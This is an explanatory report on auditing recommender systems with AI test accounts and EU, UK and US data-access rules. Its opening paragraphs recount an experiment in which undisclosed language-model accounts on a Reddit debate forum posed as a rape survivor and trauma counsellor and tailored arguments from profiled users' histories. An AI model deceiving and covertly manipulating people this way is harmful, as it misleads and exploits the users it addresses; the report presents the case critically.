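An experiment on Reddit shows why posting deserves different treatment. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a language model had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender, location and politics from that person's earlier posts and tailor the argument accordingly.

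The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would take legal action. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

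That experiment studied the people on the forum and tried to change their minds, whereas an audit studies the recommender and its agents mainly deceive the company. Morosini and colleagues had their agents engage only with existing posts to limit the effect on other users. A user whose post gets a like from an agent still receives a false signal of approval, but this is a less serious deception than inventing a rape to win an argument, as happened in the forum experiment.

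Replies seem to influence what X recommends, so auditors who want realistic agents will be tempted to have them reply to posts. But an agent that replied as an angry partisan would pick fights with real people. Researchers can instead study the effect of replies through donated feeds, or have agents reply only to people who have agreed to it. Either method gives up some control or realism, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

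### Effects on creators and bystanders

An audit's likes and views can also affect real users. The agents on X made 14,095 likes in 24 days, which is trivial for the platform as a whole but could matter to a small account. About 59 agents shared each persona, and GPT-4o's settings made them react almost identically to the same post. If X showed all 59 a post by a little-known user and it suited their persona, the post could gain dozens of likes within hours, and X might then recommend it to real people. An auditor could reduce this risk by capping how many agents can like any one post, although the cap would slightly change the behaviour policy.

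The direction of the effect also matters, because agents that seek out conspiracy theories or videos about self-harm give those videos extra watch time and sometimes likes. Advertisers may also pay to reach accounts that no person is using. The six accounts in Solarova and colleagues' TikTok results were shown 543 formal ads. The sums are tiny at this scale but would grow in audits with thousands of agents. Deleting the accounts after the audit should remove their likes and follows, but it cannot undo recommendations that the likes have already caused.

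Ethics boards may not examine these effects closely. US rules on research ethics protect "human subjects", and a board can decide that an audit of software has none, even if the test accounts interact with thousands of people. Morosini and colleagues say they obtained an "exception" from their board, which presumably means the study did not need full review. Board approval also does not affect whether an audit breaks a contract. In *Sandvig*, board approval helped the researchers show that their plans were serious enough for a court to consider, but Bates did not treat it as a defence.

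The people whose posts the agents record are the largest group affected by an audit, and they have the least say in it. The posts may reveal someone's health or politics, and deleting a post from X does not delete the researcher's copy. An auditor whose agents use a commercial model also sends each post to the company that runs the model. Running an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers avoids this.

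Protecting bystanders can make it harder for other researchers to check an audit. They need the original posts to correct labelling errors or to test how a different model would have reacted, and a list of post IDs is of little use once the posts are no longer available. Auditors could keep the full text in secure storage for a fixed period, let other researchers examine it there, and publish only the labels and totals.

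## Access to platform data under regulation

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers in the European Union can also request data that platforms hold, and regulators can inspect recommender systems. The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission enforces those rules and can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state also has its own authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's, Coimisiún na Meán, has the most work because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters there.

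### Risk assessments

Article 34 requires each of these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year. The risks Peers (2026) lists in *Digital Services Act* include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. The platform must consider how its recommender system affects each risk. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing the recommender.

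The Act does not prescribe what a platform must measure, so a company can choose figures that give little information about the risk. In its 2025 risk report, TikTok gave a single rating to a broad category that covers long sessions, dangerous challenges and repeated videos on one theme (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It rated the risk medium-high before accounting for its safeguards and medium after.

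TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", which is meant to break up series of similar videos that are harmless on their own. But as evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether a teenager still gets five sad videos in a row.

An audit agent could directly measure whether TikTok spaces out videos on the same topic. Suppose 20% of the videos in an agent's feed are about sadness. If TikTok ordered the videos randomly, the probability that any given five in a row would all be about sadness is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The auditor can shuffle the recorded feed thousands of times and count the runs of five in each version. If the real feed has fewer, TikTok is probably spacing the videos out. Spacing doesn't change how many sad videos the agent sees,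 so the auditor should also report their total share of the feed.

### Audits that the platforms pay for

Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent organization, at the platform's expense. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the platform does not follow one of the auditor's recommendations, it must explain why.

Auditors paid by the platforms they audit have a reason to be lenient, but some are not. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites, but Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks. Only the Commission, not the auditor, can impose a penalty.

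Scott and Jahangir also warn that these documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Solarova and colleagues similarly argue that, because recommender systems keep changing, nobody can declare one compliant after a single review of documents or a manager's assurances. They argue for repeated tests of what the system recommends. An Article 37 auditor could do this better than most researchers because it could compare its test accounts' feeds with the platform's own records.

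### Public data and scraping

Under Article 40(12), platforms must give researchers prompt access to data that is publicly accessible in their apps or on their websites. *Researchers' access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, explains that both academics and researchers at nonprofits qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data, and they may use it only to study systemic risks in the EU.

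The platforms handle these applications themselves. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that researchers encountered inconsistent forms, delays and poor data in the first year.

Article 40(12) does not mention scraping, but a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that platforms should not prevent eligible researchers from using publicly accessible data. The Commission relied on Article 40(12) in December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including insufficient data access for researchers. The Commission objected partly because X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. It therefore reads Article 40(12) as protecting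 at least some scraping.

Test accounts are a harder case because X's recommendation of a post to a particular account is not public, even though the post itself may be. An agent also needs a fictitious profile and likes posts, which goes beyond collecting data. The Act does not mention test accounts, and the Commission's objection to X's terms was about data collection. A researcher could argue that Article 40(12) covers an agent's recording of public posts, but would have a weaker argument that it covers opening the account. The risk of a contract claim therefore remains in Europe too.

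In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International public data about the German election, but later dismissed the application for lack of urgency. Peers notes that courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against a platform in court.

The Commission has acted against several companies over public data:

| Company | What the Commission did about researcher access | Position in late 2026 |
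|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | Accepted binding commitments | Commitments in force |
| X | Found a breach in December 2025 | Action plan approved in July 2026 |
| TikTok | Issued preliminary findings in October 2025 | No final decision reported |
| Meta | Issued preliminary findings in October 2025 | No final decision reported |

The EU approved X's plan to reverse its DSA violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In the cases against Meta and TikTok, the European Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Both companies can contest this before any final decision, as SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* explains. TikTok settled a separate dispute about advertising transparency in December 2025, according to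 Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), but that did not resolve the dispute about researchers' access to data.

### Applying for non-public data

Article 40(4) gives researchers much broader access. They can request, for example, personalized recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. A national coordinator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. The Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation it adopted in July 2025, and researchers have been able to apply since October 2025.

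Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether X's algorithmic feed shows Europeans more toxic posts than the chronological feed does. Its application would go through these steps:

1. Define the risk and the data. The team links its question to a risk in Article 34, such as harm to civic discourse. It asks for the posts that X showed to 20,000 randomly chosen EU users who used both feeds in the same month, with the time and position of each post but no names.
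2. Prove that it qualifies. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be free of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They need a plan for managing the data and an assessment of the privacy risks. They also have to show that the project needs all the data they ask for, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. Submit the application. It goes through the DSA Data Access Portal, which HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page from the Croatian regulator, describes. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* offers two routes. The team can apply to the Dutch coordinator, which makes a first assessment and forwards it to Ireland, or directly to the Irish regulator.
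4. Wait for the decision. The Irish regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide on a complete application. If it approves, the researchers become "vetted" and X receives a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. Deal with X's objections. X has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.
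6. Receive the data. The reasoned request sets out how X must provide access. For sensitive records, this may mean that the researchers analyse them in a secure environment and take away only the results.

The first step is hard because the team has to name data it has never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS considers these catalogues superficial so far (September 2026 talk, summarized in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). A team comparing X with TikTok also needs a separate application for each.

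Feed histories alone would not show that ranking caused a difference in toxicity between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, because people may open the algorithmic feed when they are bored and the chronological one during breaking news. Experiments that the platform has run on its users are better evidence, and the delegated act lists tests of new features among the data that researchers can request.

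TikTok appears to have run an experiment that would suit a request for platform data. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review that described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing its feeds with everyone else's would show how well the changes worked on real people, and no outside audit could reproduce that comparison.

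### Applications so far

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. No researcher had obtained any data by then, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.

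According to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk, dated 16 September, no applications for data access had been approved yet. The coordinators were sending applications back to researchers for several rounds of questions. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own application in *If at first you don't succeed*.

For almost 11 months after the Article 40(4) procedure opened, nobody received non-public data through it. Pecher and colleagues, in contrast, ran their last TikTok accounts in January 2026 and published the results in March. Later applications may go faster once the regulators have handled the first ones, but a researcher who wants to study an election three months away cannot count on getting the data in time.

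### Regulators that run their own tests

Regulators can act without waiting for researchers. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

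Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". According to Martin, the Commission considers TikTok's remedies ineffective because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

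The Commission may have used test accounts to find this out, but it has not said so. Officials keep the methods secret so that platforms cannot game future tests, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the methods for the problems that have affected academic audits, such as unrealistic behaviour or unreliable labels. TikTok can examine the evidence and has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

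The audits by Jamie and colleagues and by Mosnar and colleagues support the Commission's view that watch time strongly shapes the feed. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations and rely more on what users say they want. Neither audit measured harm to viewers, so the claim that such feeds damage mental health needs other evidence.

Other authorities have been more open about posing as users. In 2023, investigators for New Mexico's attorney general opened Facebook and Instagram accounts in the names of invented children, and the state used the material those accounts received in its lawsuit against Meta. The Commission also used mystery shoppers in its case against the online marketplace Temu, but they looked for illegal products, which is simpler than measuring a personalized feed.

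### Britain and the United States

In Britain, where the DSA does not apply, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. The Act gives researchers no right to data unless ministers make such regulations. In September 2026, a taskforce on access to social media data concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

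*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, by the lead author of the taskforce's report (Boutopoulou, 2026), points out that research tools have disappeared while governments intervene more. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. The British government expects similar protections for teenagers in the UK. Researchers could use a test account to confirm that the limits exist, but they would need data from real teenagers to find out whether teenagers spend less time on Instagram at night.

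Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, already has stronger powers than researchers do. It can require a platform to test its algorithm while Ofcom staff watch remotely.

In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would protect auditors from lawsuits and require platforms to supply data to research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. If Congress passed it, companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, as X did with a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that X would probably win. A requirement to hand over feed records might survive a challenge more easily, because companies would not have to describe their opinions about controversial speech.

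In the meantime, American researchers can use the European procedure under Article 40(4), which does not require applicants to be based in the EU. Their project must concern risks in the EU, however, so the data might show how X treats users in France but not how it treats users in Ohio.

### X's published code as evidence

X has published parts of its ranking code without requiring an application. Auditors can use the code to check whether a rule existed in the published version, but they cannot determine how much the rule changed anyone's feed because parts of the system are missing.

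Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, and even an accurate release goes out of date quickly. X reportedly changed its reply predictor two months after the May 2026 release, so an auditor who used that code to explain an August feed could be describing a system that X had already replaced.

The small trained model in the May release allows a partial test. An auditor could give it the posts that an agent saw and compare its ranking with the order in which X displayed them. A close match would suggest that the published model resembles the one X uses, but a poor match might only mean that the small model is less accurate. The test also leaves out every post that X considered and rejected, because the agent never saw those.

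The Commission can demand much more than X publishes. Article 40 lets it order a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. A year later, SCL reports, the Commission extended its investigation to the risks of X's recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. But the public may never see most of this material, because companies can ask the Commission to keep business secrets confidential.

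### What platform records and agents can each show

Platform records and agent audits have almost opposite weaknesses:

| Question | Platform records | Audit agents |
|---|---|---|
| What did real people see? | Shown directly | Depends on how realistic the agents are |
| Does a birth date change the feed? | Hard to separate from behaviour | Tested by changing only the date |
| How could the platform distort the result? | By leaving out or altering records | By recognizing the accounts and treating them differently |
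| How long does it take? | No approvals in almost 11 months | Weeks or months |
| Who can do it? | Vetted academics, for non-public data | Anyone who accepts the legal risk |

An auditor who has both a platform's records and data collected through test accounts can check one against the other. Mosnar and colleagues did this on a small scale with their data request to TikTok, but data protection law entitled them only to the records of their own test accounts. A larger check could test the records that a platform supplies about all its users.

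#### Using agents to check the records

Suppose an auditor runs 200 agents on X for a month and gives the regulator a sealed list of their accounts. At the end of the month, X sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of each European account's feed history, a short code that would change if anyone later edited the history. The regulator then opens the list and asks X for the agents' histories, which the auditor compares with what the agents recorded. X cannot edit those histories after it learns which accounts they belong to, because the fingerprints would no longer match.

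This needs surprisingly little data. If X had left out 1% of posts at random, the chance of finding at least one gap among 300 recorded posts would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

X would have more reason to leave out toxic posts than harmless ones. To have the same chance of detecting that 1% of toxic posts were missing, the auditor would need about 300 recorded toxic posts. About 5.4% of posts in the algorithmic feeds of Morosini and colleagues' agents were toxic, so the auditor would need about 5,600 recorded posts in total. The 200 agents would collect enough within three days if each recorded 12 posts a day from that feed.

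The check fails if X can recognize the agents, because it could then keep accurate records for them and alter everyone else's. The auditor should therefore use accounts that behave as much like people as possible, and also recruit volunteers to record their own feeds.

#### Using the records to check the agents

The records can also show whether the agents' feeds resemble those of real people. The auditor first uses them to set how often agents like posts, open replies and follow new accounts. The next step is to divide real users into groups by behaviour and run agents that imitate each group. If the agents are realistic, then:

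**Predicted average** = the sum over all groups of (share of real users × toxic share in the agents' feeds)

Suppose 70% of users rarely react, 25% react sometimes and 5% react often, and the agents that imitate these groups get feeds that are 2%, 4% and 8% toxic. The predicted average is 0.7 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 8% = 2.8%. If the platform's records show an average of 2.9% for real users, the agents have passed one test. If the records show 5%, the agents lack something that affects real users' feeds, such as friends or a long history.

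Agents use new accounts, so the auditor should first compare them with people who have just joined. The auditor should also check each group separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

Once the agents pass, the auditor can use them to study questions they can't answer from the records alone. Suppose changing only the birth date raises the toxic share by one percentage point for agents that react often. The auditor can then estimate how many users the effect reaches by counting the real people of that age in the records who also react often.

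### Audits that run inside the platform

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose "platform-supported auditing", in which the auditor never receives anyone's feed history. They argue that an auditor can study many kinds of platform using limited access to the relevance scores that the recommender calculates for each user.

To test for gender bias in job advertising, for example, an auditor would upload an advertisement and choose a group of women and a group of men with similar qualifications. The platform would use the same model that runs its feed to score the advertisement for each person. It would then return only a summary of the scores for each group. If the women's scores were much lower, the platform would be less likely to show them the advertisement.

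Before returning the summary, the platform adds a small amount of random noise, a method called differential privacy. The noise hides the effect of any one person on the result, but it makes the comparison less precise, so the auditor needs a larger sample. For the fairness measure that Imana and colleagues studied, the sample had to be about four times as large in typical cases and at most 6.34 times. An audit that needs 1,000 people without the noise would usually need about 4,000 with it, a small number for a platform with millions of users.

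This design protects users' privacy and the company's code, and it tests real people's profiles instead of invented ones. But a platform can adjust the scores and filter posts afterwards, so two groups with equal scores could still see different feeds. The auditor would also have to trust that the platform used its live model.

Agents could test both weak points. The auditor could submit a set of public posts and ask X for each post's average score among a group of users, without revealing that those users are all agents. If X answers honestly, posts with higher scores should generally appear more often in the agents' feeds. Filters and other rules would make the match imperfect, but if high-scoring posts appeared no more often than low-scoring ones, the regulator would have good reason to inspect the live system.
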